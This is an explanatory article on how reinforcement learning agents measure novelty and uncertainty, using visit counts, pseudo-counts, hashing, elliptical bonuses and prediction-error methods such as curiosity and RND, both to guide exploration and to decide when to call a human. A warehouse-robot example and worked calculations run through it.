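# Using novelty and uncertainty signals to direct exploration and human intervention in reinforcement learning

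## Familiarity, novelty and uncertainty in a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result rather than the right answer, and adjusts. It therefore learns only from the situations it has encountered, and it visits some of these thousands of times, others once or twice, and most possible situations never. An agent that can estimate how well its experience covers the present situation can use the estimate in two ways. During training, it can seek out poorly covered situations to learn about them. Once deployed, it can stop in such a situation and call a human.

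### The learning loop

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets the problem out as a loop between the agent and its environment. At each time step the agent is in some *state*: the situation, as far as it matters for what happens next. The agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action in each state, picks an action. The environment returns a new observation, from which the agent works out its next state, and a *reward* scores the action it took. The agent's goal is a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible. For a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_0$, that sum is the *value* of the state:

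$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible sequences of random outcomes.

A state's reward and value can differ a lot. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that a state may give little immediate reward and still have a high value because it usually leads to states with high rewards. For example, a delivery robot gets no reward at its charging dock, but the dock has a high value because the robot must recharge to keep making deliveries.

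In the simplest version of the loop, the observation reveals the whole state, but often it reveals only part of it. For example, a camera shows a closed door but not what is behind it, so the agent has to build an internal state from what it has observed so far. The agent can only judge familiarity from this internal state, so if it represents two different situations the same way, it treats experience of one as experience of the other.

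Because the agent learns values from its own experience, it must choose at every step whether to *exploit*, taking the action with the highest estimated value, or *explore*, taking another action to improve its estimates. An agent that only exploits can settle on the first decent option it finds and never discover a better one, while an agent that only explores never uses what it learns. Where outcomes are partly random, one try reveals little about an option's value, so exploring means trying the same unpromising option several times. The hardest case is estimating the value of an option the decision maker has never tried. *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Gershman and Niv, 2015) treats this as a problem of induction, since any estimate has to come from experience with something else.

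### Four aisles

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot chooses one of four aisles to drive through for each delivery. Each delivery earns a reward between 0 and 1, with faster deliveries earning more. The robot records how many times it has visited each aisle and the average reward it got there.

| Aisle | Visits so far | Estimated reward per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 |
| B | 100 | 0.65 |
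| C | 16 | 0.50 |
| D | 1 | 0.30 |

A robot that only exploits takes aisle A every time. Whether that is sensible depends on how reliable its estimates for the other three aisles are. The estimate of 0.65 for aisle B is based on a hundred deliveries, while the 0.30 for aisle D is based on a single trip, when a pallet may have blocked the way.

### Novelty and surprise

*Familiarity* is how much relevant experience an agent has of a state. *Novelty* is the opposite, and is high for states the agent has rarely or never encountered. *Surprise* is a mismatch between what the agent expected and what it observed.

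People, including researchers, use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, but *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) argues that they involve different mechanisms. A system has to check its memory for an earlier encounter to detect novelty, whereas detecting surprise requires comparing an observation with a prediction and needn't involve a memory search. Something can therefore be, in the paper's words, "unanticipated without being un-experienced".

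Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give an everyday case. You come home and the fridge is gone, because your flatmate has sent it off for repair. If you didn't know about the repair, the gap in the kitchen is surprising. If you did, the kitchen without its fridge is still a new sight, but it surprises nobody. They define the two quantities separately:

$$\text{novelty of } s = -\log p(s), \qquad \text{surprise at } s_{t+1} \propto \frac{1}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

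The first $p$ is the share of all observations so far in which the state appeared, with a small correction to keep it above zero. The second is the probability that the agent's model of the world assigned to this next state, given the previous state and action. Novelty is therefore a property of a state and surprise a property of a transition, so the same state can be surprising when the agent reaches it by one route and fully expected when it arrives by another.

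Their experiment separates novelty from surprise. Twelve people clicked through a network of eleven images, looking for a goal image, with no sign of progress until they found it. They needed 118 actions, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000 on average. Most wrong clicks led back to the same few "trap" images, which soon became familiar, so the most novel images were the ones near the goal and a preference for novelty led people toward it. After five rounds the experimenters swapped two of the images without telling anyone. Both images were familiar by then, but they were in unexpected positions, so every transition into them was surprising, and people quickly learned the new layout. In the model that best fitted these choices, novelty drives the search and surprise sets how fast the learner revises what it knows.

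Separating the effects of novelty and unexpectedness takes some design work. Modirshanechi (2024) observes in *Seeking the new, learning from the unexpected* that a picture nobody has seen before is always unexpected as well, so a reaction to it could be a reaction to either property. Leaving a tone out of a regular series avoids this problem, because the silence is unexpected but there is no new stimulus to react to.

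For the robot, the clearest case of novelty on its own is a new but predictable room, such as a meeting room it has never entered on a corridor where it has already served twelve identical ones. Its visit count for this room is zero, so the room is maximally novel by that measure. But the robot's predictions hold inside the room, and it already knows how to cross the floor, so the count would overstate how much it has to learn. Whether the room is also *unfamiliar* depends on which past experience is relevant to it, which a visit count alone can't determine.

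### Missing knowledge and plain chance

A prediction can be uncertain because the agent lacks knowledge (*epistemic uncertainty*) or because of randomness in the world (*aleatoric uncertainty*). More experience can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more experience of the same kind does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

Suppose a slot machine pays one coin on half of all pulls and nothing on the rest, and a player has pulled the lever 10,000 times. The player's estimate of the winning rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 10{,}000} = 0.005$, so hardly any epistemic uncertainty is left. The machine is familiar and well understood, but the player still can't predict the next pull. Its outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, however many pulls came before. If the machine also paid a jackpot about once in a thousand pulls, each jackpot would be surprising, even though the player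 had seen it before and would learn almost nothing from seeing it again.

The meeting room is the reverse case, with high novelty and little uncertainty of either sort. Aisle D differs from both, since the robot has been there once and a second trip could change its estimate a good deal.

In *Novelty and uncertainty interact to regulate the balance between exploration and exploitation*, Cockburn, Man and colleagues (2021) found that people respond differently to novelty and uncertainty. Their 32 participants visited twenty imaginary casinos and chose between pairs of slot machines. Some machines looked familiar from earlier casinos, but every casino reset the odds, so a familiar machine could have unknown odds. When two machines had about the same expected payout, people tended to choose the one they had rarely seen. Between two familiar machines, they tended to avoid the one whose odds they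 knew less well. A second group of 79 people showed the same pattern. Treating novelty and uncertainty as one quantity would have made these opposite preferences partly cancel out.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements. Additional measurements may remove part of the randomness. Delays in aisle B may look random to a robot that sees only its own clock, but turn out to follow the forklift timetable once the robot has access to it.

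There is also no single agreed number behind either word. The most widely used formula in machine learning treats epistemic uncertainty as a remainder:

$$\underbrace{H[p(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[p(z \mid \theta)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The first term is the spread of the overall prediction for an outcome $z$. The second is the average spread within each version $\theta$ of the model that the data still allow, and represents the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the disagreement between versions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that with finite data this difference only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. The paper also lists competing definitions that go by the same name, some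 based on the density of the training data and others on variance.

*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers quantify uncertainty in language-model agents, gives a sharper example. A learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each completely certain and each contradicting the other. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between the models, but close to zero if defined as the number of models still in play. Both definitions are reasonable. The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and irreducible randomness still holds (a million more pulls won't help the gambler), but a system's "epistemic uncertainty" means little until one knows the formula used to calculate it.

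### Two meanings of familiarity uncertainty

*Familiarity uncertainty* is how unsure it is that an agent's past experience covers a state. Two rather different predicaments fit that description.

An agent can recognize that a state is new but not know what to do there. *Learning by Observation of Agent Software Images* (2014) describes an agent designed for this situation, which learns by watching experts. If it has never watched an expert under the present conditions, it probably has no good action to propose. The agent counts how many unfamiliar conditions it meets in a row and resets the count when it meets a familiar one. If the count gets too high, the agent's confidence drops to a preset low level and it goes back to watching instead of acting.

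In the other predicament the agent can't tell whether it has been here before. Sanders, Wilson and Gershman (2020), in *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference*, model this for animals, to explain why neurons that track a rat's location sometimes switch to a new pattern when its surroundings change. Their model weighs each known place $c$, along with the possibility of a place never visited, against the present observations $y$ by Bayes' rule:

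$$P(c \mid y) \propto P(y \mid c)\,P(c)$$

The model received twenty observations of one place with four cues, and then a test observation. It assigned the test observation to the known place when no cue had changed, and to a new place when all four had. When one or two cues had changed, the evidence was nearly even between the known place and a new one.

These two kinds of doubt don't rise and fall together. Suppose the warehouse refits aisle A while the robot is away. The more shelves and floor markings have moved, the less useful the robot's old habits are, so its doubt about what to do should keep growing. Its doubt about whether this is still aisle A grows at first and then shrinks, because an aisle in which everything has changed is plainly somewhere new. A signal that tracked only this second doubt would be close to zero when the robot is least sure what to do.

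An agent can also misjudge familiarity without being uncertain. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) defines novelty through the agent's own recognition function, which turns each observation into an internal state. The agent identifies the world as novel when that internal state belongs to a designated set. This set may be empty, in which case the agent finds nothing novel, whatever it observes.

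Real detectors have partial blind spots of this kind. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests familiarity estimates for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. In one test, the instruction named objects that weren't in the scene. The instruction and the scene were each familiar, so detectors that looked at a single raw input did no better than chance. Detectors that read the policy's combined representation of its inputs did detect the mismatch. But when the experimenters shifted the robot's reported position, scores for the policy as a whole missed the error or caught only part of it, while a detector on the raw position reading caught it every time. The paper suggests using several detectors side by side, which would also show a human helper whether to check the wrist camera or rephrase the instruction.

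### One signal, opposite uses

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) call for a single estimate of epistemic uncertainty that serves both learning and safety. It should fall as the agent trains longer in one environment and be higher in environments very unlike that one. High epistemic uncertainty then marks places worth exploring during training, and states in which the agent doesn't know what to do when it is in use. They want aleatoric uncertainty estimated separately, because an agent can learn little from a region with a noisy sensor, and an unpredictable region may be dangerous. A signal that mixes the two kinds of uncertainty can draw the agent towards noise.

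They also point out that a good agent should cope with environments somewhat different from those it trained in, so an alarm that goes off at every difference would stop it in places it could have handled. The signal should be high where the agent's skills fail to carry over, which is harder to estimate than whether something has changed.

Nothing in the number itself decides between approach and retreat. Psychologists count novelty among the causes of both exploration and avoidance, as Barto and colleagues note. In the casino experiment, Cockburn and colleagues found that people grew more reluctant to try uncertain machines as the end of a visit drew near, which makes sense: knowledge of the odds is worth nothing once there are no pulls left to use it on. (Their taste for novel machines grew over the same stretch, which is harder to justify.)

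The robot has one recorded visit to aisle D, both on a test night in an empty building and at noon when people are walking between the shelves. On the test night, a wrong turn wastes a few minutes, and what the robot learns can improve every later delivery. At noon, the same wrong turn could injure someone, but the robot can call a nearby supervisor.

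## Measuring novelty by counting visits

The simplest novelty signal, a number meant to rise as familiarity falls, comes from counting visits. The warehouse robot already has a visit count for each aisle, but it needs a rule for weighing a high, reliable estimate in a familiar aisle against a low, unreliable one in an aisle it has rarely visited. The simplest setting for such a rule is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a player chooses one of several slot machines each turn without knowing their average payouts.

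### A bonus for rarely tried options

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1. The player tries every machine once, and from then on plays whichever machine $j$ has the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from machine $j$ so far, $n_j$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $n$ is the number of plays on all machines together. The second term is an *exploration bonus*, extra credit for being unfamiliar. The robot has made 517 deliveries, which gives these scores:

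| Aisle | Visits | Estimated reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| B | 100 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| C | 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| D | 1 | 0.30 | 3.53 | 3.83 |

UCB1 sends the robot down aisle D, which has the lowest estimate of the four. If D keeps averaging 0.30, its total will fall below aisle C's after ten more trips, and the robot will switch to C.

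The square root comes from the statistics of averages. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the Chernoff-Hoeffding inequality gives a bound of $e^{-2 n_j c^2}$ on the chance that the average of $n_j$ rewards falls short of the true mean by $c$ or more. Setting this bound equal to $n^{-4}$ and solving for $c$ gives exactly the UCB1 bonus, so the bonus is the amount by which the robot could plausibly be underrating an aisle. Random errors partly cancel in an average, but halving the remaining error takes four times as many visits, which is why aisle A, with four times as many visits as B, has half the bonus. The logarithm in the numerator makes an aisle's bonus grow slowly while the robot visits other aisles, so the robot never permanently stops visiting any aisle.

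Auer and colleagues prove that if a machine's true average lies $\Delta$ below the best one, UCB1 plays it at most $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ times on average in $n$ plays, plus a constant of about 4.3. For an aisle that is 0.2 worse than the best, the first term is roughly 2,300 trips in 100,000. The total loss under UCB1 therefore grows only with the logarithm of $n$, whereas a robot that picked a random aisle on a fixed share of trips would keep losing reward at a constant rate. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth in the long run. In Auer and colleagues' simulations, however, random exploration that decreased over time usually did best when it was tuned to the problem, though it got worse quickly when it was badly tuned.

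### Bonuses that reach across many steps

A bandit player's choice has no effect on what is available next. In most reinforcement learning problems an action also moves the agent to a new state, and the unfamiliar states may be many steps away. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the idea to this case with an algorithm called MBIE-EB. The agent counts how often it has taken each action $a$ in each state $s$, and computes its action values from

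$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a') + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

$\hat{R}$ is the average reward the agent has received for that action, and $\hat{T}$ is the fraction of times the action led to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The bonus weight $\beta$ sets how much the exploration bonus counts relative to the task reward, and choosing it is a separate problem. Because each state's value includes the value of what follows, a bonus on one barely tried action raises the value of every route that leads to it. The robot may therefore drive through two aisles it knows well to reach a loading bay it has seen once.

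With high probability, the agent is guaranteed to follow a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible at all but a limited number of time steps. The proof requires a $\beta$ large enough that the agent almost never underestimates an action's value. The action it rates highest is then either close to the best or rated highly because of a bonus it could reach later. In the second case, the agent has a fair chance of soon reaching a state-action pair it has rarely tried. This can happen only a limited number of times, because there are finitely many pairs and each becomes familiar after enough tries.

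This argument assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that observes its exact state, and the particular $\beta$ that the theorem prescribes. It puts no limit on when the bad steps happen, and the agent need not know when it has found a good policy. The bound is also very loose. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of bad steps is at most

$$\frac{|S|^2 |A|}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^6}$$

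for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. With a hundred states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is forty trillion. The best lower bound that Strehl and Littman knew of comes to about 40,000 for the same problem. So the theorem establishes that counting works in principle, and has little to tell an engineer about how long it will take.

Counts can also steer an agent without a bonus. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) defines the familiarity of a state-action pair after $N$ visits as $1/(1 + 1/N)$, which is 0.5 after one visit and 0.94 after sixteen. The familiarity of a whole route is the product of the familiarities of the states along it, so a route through ten states with sixteen visits each scores only 0.55. The agent starts each episode (one run of the task from start to finish) by heading for a subgoal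 that is neither completely new nor too familiar, then sets out from there for the main goal. The aim is to explore outward from places the agent can reliably reach.

### When no state recurs exactly

All of these methods need states to recur. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera also captures trees moving outside the window, clocks and a television screen. No two of its images are identical, so every count is 1 and every state looks equally new.

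Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, get around this with a *density model*, a program that learns from the observations so far and assigns a probability to any observation, including ones it has never met. Let $\rho$ be the probability the model gives to an observation now, and $\rho'$ the probability it would give after seeing that observation once more. If the model were simply keeping a tally, with $N$ sightings of this observation among $n$ in total, the two probabilities would be

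$$\rho = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

For a model that does something more complicated, Bellemare and colleagues treat $N$ and $n$ as unknowns and solve for them. The left-hand equation gives $n = N/\rho$. Putting this into the other one gives $\rho'(N/\rho + 1) = N + 1$, and collecting the terms in $N$ leaves

$$N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

This $N$ is the *pseudo-count*. For a state seen once in 100 steps, counting visits directly gives $\rho = 1/100$ and $\rho' = 2/101$. The numerator is $\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{99}{101} = \frac{99}{10100}$ and the denominator is $\frac{200 - 101}{10100} = \frac{99}{10100}$, so $N = 1$, which matches the actual number of visits.

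The formula becomes useful when the model generalises. Suppose the robot photographs aisle A with a shadow across the floor that it has never recorded before. The true count of this image is zero, but the model has been trained on hundreds of similar images, so it might give this one a probability of 0.0100 and raise that only to 0.0101 after training on it. Because the probability rises so little, the pseudo-count is high, at about 99, and the image counts as familiar.

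The density model must not assign an observation a lower probability after training on it, because the pseudo-count would then be negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out that the model's learning rate must also fall over time. For example, if a model always moves 1% of its probability onto the latest observation, then $\rho' = 0.99\rho + 0.01$ and the formula reduces to $N = 99\rho$, so the pseudo-count can never exceed 99, however often the state occurs.

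Image models usually work with log probabilities, so implementations often use these to approximate the pseudo-count. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) defines the *prediction gain* as $\log \rho' - \log \rho$ and estimates the pseudo-count as $1/(e^{\text{gain}} - 1)$. For the state seen once in 100 steps, this gives 1.02 instead of the exact 1.

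### Pseudo-counts on Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues first checked that their pseudo-counts behaved like real counts in the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. They had the agent alternately wait for 250,000 frames and walk upward for 250,000, and tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side. It was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had made 1,285 crossings and spent about 140,000 frames at its starting position, but the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these figures and the ratio between them was different. This matters less for an exploration bonus, whose weight is adjustable anyway, than it would for a rule such as "call a human in any state with fewer than ten visits".

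Their main test was Montezuma's Revenge, then perhaps the hardest Atari game for learning agents. To leave the opening room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open one of two doors. Points are so rare that most published agents averaged close to zero. The experimenters trained a standard deep learning agent (a variant of DQN, which learns action values from screen images) with and without a bonus of

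$$0.05 \times (N + 0.01)^{-1/2}$$

The density model worked on greyscale images shrunk to 42 by 42 pixels and predicted each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level and was averaging 2,461 points, while the agent without it had seen two rooms. By 100 million frames, the agent with the bonus was averaging 3,439 points, the highest average reported by 2016, and one run was consistently scoring 6,600.

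This result also depended on a change the experimenters had made to how the agent learns from delayed rewards. Without that change, the agent with the bonus still explored far more, but it couldn't retain what it learned and its performance soon collapsed. When the experimenters added the bonus to a different learner, A3C, and trained it on 60 games, the number of games in which it failed to do clearly better than random play fell from 15 to 10. In some other games the bonus lowered the score, as in Up 'n Down, where the average dropped from 34,363 to 8,706. Most Atari games don't need deliberate exploration, and in those games a bonus can draw the agent away from points it would otherwise have scored.

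The same experiments offer some support for the square root. Bonuses of $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/N$ did about equally well up to 50 million frames, but $1/\sqrt{N}$ was ahead by 200 million. A 2009 proof by Kolter and Ng also supports the square root, showing that any bonus capped at a multiple of $1/N$ fades too soon to guarantee near-optimal learning.

### Counting features instead of states

Another approach is to sort observations into groups and count the groups. *#Exploration* (2016) does so with a hashing method called SimHash:

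$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(A\, g(s)\big)$$

The function $g$ turns the state into a list of numbers, and $A$ is a matrix of random numbers with $k$ rows. Each row defines a random plane through the origin, and the sign records which side of the plane $g(s)$ lies on, so each state gets a code $\phi(s)$ of $k$ bits. The agent counts how many times each code has occurred and receives a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n(\phi(s))}$, where $n$ is that count. Unlike MBIE-EB, this method counts states rather than state-action pairs, so it rewards the agent for reaching a rarely visited state but not directly for trying a new action there.

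States that point in similar directions tend to get the same code, and $k$ sets how similar they must be. Two states 10 degrees apart agree on all bits of a 16-bit code about 40% of the time, but on all bits of a 64-bit code less than 3% of the time. *VDSC* (2024), a paper on when agents should explore, describes this as a balance between generalising across states and telling them apart. SimHash doesn't account for which differences matter, so a large change in lighting may alter the code while a small obstacle may not.

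In their 2022 paper, Henaff and colleagues replace the groups with a continuous measure. Their method, E3B, describes each state by a list of learned features $\phi(s)$ and pays the bonus

$$b(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} C^{-1} \phi(s), \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{u} \phi(u)\,\phi(u)^{\top}$$

The sum runs over the states $u$ that the agent has already visited in the current episode. The matrix $C$ records how much experience the agent has in each direction of feature space, and the small constant $\lambda$ ensures that $C$ has an inverse. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the agent has seen sixteen states with features $(1, 0)$. Another state with these features gets a bonus of $1/16.1$, or about 0.06. A state with features $(0, 1)$ gets $1/0.1 = 10$, and one in between, at $(0.6, 0.8)$, gets about 6.4. The bonus is called "elliptical" because it is constant along ellipses in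 feature space. If each state has its own separate feature, the bonus is one over the number of visits to that state in this episode, apart from $\lambda$.

E3B learns the features by training a network to predict which action the agent took between two successive states. The clock on the wall does not help predict the action, so the features tend to omit it.

Tests on MiniHack, a set of small tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack, show how much the features matter. The observations include a time counter, so no two in an episode are the same. NovelD, an earlier method that gives a bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode, failed when it used the whole observation as the state. When Henaff and colleagues had it count only the agent's position, it did very well on navigation tasks and failed on tasks that involve using objects. Counting only the game's text messages produced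 the opposite result. E3B received the full observation, did well on both kinds of task and had the best overall score across 16 tasks. It did significantly worse with random features instead of learned ones.

### Lifelong and episodic counts

A *lifelong* count covers everything the agent has ever experienced, while an *episodic* count starts again from zero with each episode. UCB1, MBIE-EB and pseudo-counts are lifelong, and E3B is episodic. NovelD uses both:

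$$b = \max\big(w(s_{t+1}) - \alpha\, w(s_t),\, 0\big) \times \mathbb{1}\big[N_e(s_{t+1}) = 1\big]$$

Here $w$ is a lifelong novelty score computed from a network's prediction errors, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $N_e$ is the number of visits to a state in the current episode. The agent earns a bonus for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one, but only the first time it reaches the less familiar state in that episode.

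Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two sorts of count directly. Their agent had to get through a series of rooms with lava for walls, and touching a wall ended the episode. It received a reward only at the goal and a bonus based on counts of its position. The experimenters varied how many different maps the episodes drew from. The table gives the average reward over five training runs:

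| Number of maps | Lifelong counts | Episodic counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| New map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Episodic counts work better than lifelong counts when the level changes every episode. With lifelong counts, the agent uses up the bonus for visiting, say, the top left corner on earlier maps, so it has no reason to go there on a later map where that corner holds the goal.

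Episodic counts also have a weakness, because they don't direct the agent to places it missed in earlier episodes. An agent might face ten corridors, each long enough to take up a whole episode, with a reward at the end of one. Every corridor earns the same episodic bonus every time, so the agent has no reason to prefer one it hasn't tried, and its chance of success stays at one in ten. With lifelong counts, the bonus in a corridor shrinks with repeated visits until the agent moves on to another. On a fixed map with many dead ends, agents scored 0.96 with lifelong counts and 0.10 with episodic counts.

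Lifelong counts can still work when levels change. When the agent in the lava rooms counted text messages instead of positions, lifelong counts scored 0.99 even with a new map every episode, against 0.59 for episodic counts. A message such as "The door opens!" is a sign of progress on any map. How well lifelong counts work depends on whether the things the agent counts have the same value from one episode to the next.

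A designer who can't tell in advance whether the episodic or lifelong bonus will work better can multiply the two. In the same tests, the product scored between 0.83 and 0.99 on all four combinations of task and feature that Henaff and colleagues tried. They also tried adding the two bonuses on the MiniHack tasks, using versions that don't rely on counts, and found no meaningful gain over the episodic bonus alone. This is probably because the lifelong bonus shrinks during training until the episodic bonus dominates the sum.

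### Which states are alike

Each of these methods relies on a notion of similarity, whether or not its designer chose it. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address where their model's generalisation comes from. Their density model scores images by patterns of neighbouring pixels, which works for games in which new rooms look different, but new parts of a warehouse may look like those already visited.

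If the notion is too fine, everything counts as new, including every MiniHack observation with its time counter and the robot's thirteenth identical meeting room. (Language models pose a harder version of this problem, since their long answers almost never repeat word for word.)

If the count groups situations too coarsely, the agent treats new situations as familiar. For example, after a hundred night-time test runs, a robot that counts only its position will rate an aisle as thoroughly familiar at noon, when people are walking through it. During training, the agent misses some learning as a result. A robot that relies on the count to decide when to call a human will fail to call one in the situation the call was meant for.

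Two states can also look identical but have different histories. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested E3B and NovelD on a task where an agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and every false step sends it back to the start. Both bonuses look only at the current observation, so they can reward the agent for probing but can't help it remember what it found. Adding E3B raised the success rate of an agent with one of the stronger memory networks from 17% to 63%. An agent with a GRU, an older type of memory network, rose from 14% to 18%, and one with no memory fell from 6% to zero. When the researchers instead rewarded each step of progress along the path, adding E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five memory networks tested.

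Even with a sensible notion of similarity, an agent may learn little from a rarely seen state. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent that maximises a pseudo-count bonus does not take the one action that would answer its open question.

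## Measuring novelty by prediction error and disagreement

A neural network usually predicts better on inputs that resemble its training data. If it trains only on the agent's own experience, its error on a new observation roughly measures how unfamiliar that observation is, without a count or a density model. Another measure is disagreement within an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task. Their predictions differ most where they have had little data. Both measures still depend on a notion of similarity, which now comes from how the networks generalise.

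### Predicting the effect of an action

A *forward model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used the error of a forward model as an exploration bonus, called curiosity. The model did not predict raw images, because unpredictable details that make no difference to the agent would keep the error high. For example, if a camera faces a tree in a breeze, no model can predict where every leaf will be.

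Their method therefore learns features that leave such details out, in the same way as E3B. An encoder turns each state $s$ into a list of features $\phi(s)$ and trains together with an *inverse model*, which works out the agent's action from the features before and after it. The forward model then predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$, and the bonus is

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

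where $\eta$ sets the scale. Suppose there are two features, $\eta$ is 1, and the model predicts $(0.2, 0.9)$ when the true values are $(0.5, 0.5)$. The bonus is $(0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125$. After more training on the same move the model might predict $(0.48, 0.52)$, and the bonus drops to 0.0004.

Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to keep anything that can affect the agent, including things it can't control. Training on the inverse model doesn't guarantee this. Seeing an approaching forklift doesn't help predict which way a warehouse robot has just steered, so the features may omit the forklift, and the bonus will then stay low when the forklift does something new. An exploring agent learns a little less as a result, but a robot that relies on the bonus for safety could miss a hazard.

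The main test was a search for a vest in a nine-room map of the 3-D game Doom, with a reward only for finding it. When agents started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, those with the curiosity bonus always found it and those without a bonus never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent got a perfect score in 66% of runs (with only three runs per method), while a version that predicted raw pixels always failed. Agents given random numbers as the bonus never reached the vest from 270 steps away, so the benefit did not come from extra reward as such.

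In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on the bonus alone crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying cut it off from new scenes. It got stuck at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. On the third level, further training reduced the average distance it covered from 319 to 98. The bonus had almost disappeared in the part of the level the agent could reach, so little was left to reinforce the skills it already had.

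### Random network distillation

Forward-model error stays high wherever outcomes are random, which can trap a curious agent in front of a source of noise. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this by choosing a prediction problem without a random answer. Their method, RND, uses two networks. The *target* network $f$ has random weights that never change. The *predictor* $\hat f$ trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations the agent has met. The bonus for an observation $x$ is the remaining error:

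$$r(x) = \big\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The target's outputs are a meaningless but fixed function of the observation, and the predictor learns to match them only on observations like those it has trained on.

Suppose a target multiplies two features by the random weights 0.8 and −0.5 and adds the results. The predictor starts with both weights at zero and trains on many observations with features $(1, 0)$. It learns the weight 0.8, but its second weight stays at zero because the training data contain no information about the target's second weight.

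| Observation | Target | Predictor | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), often seen | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8), partly new | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| (0, 1), entirely new | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The partly new observation gets 64% of the entirely new one's bonus, the same proportion as with E3B's elliptical bonus. But if the target's second weight had happened to be 0.01, the entirely new observation would have had almost no error. Real target networks have many outputs, so such a coincidence is unlikely to occur in all of them.

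Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first reflects how unfamiliar an input is. RND avoids randomness by using a deterministic target, and it avoids the predictor's limits if the predictor can represent that target exactly. Imperfect training can still add error.

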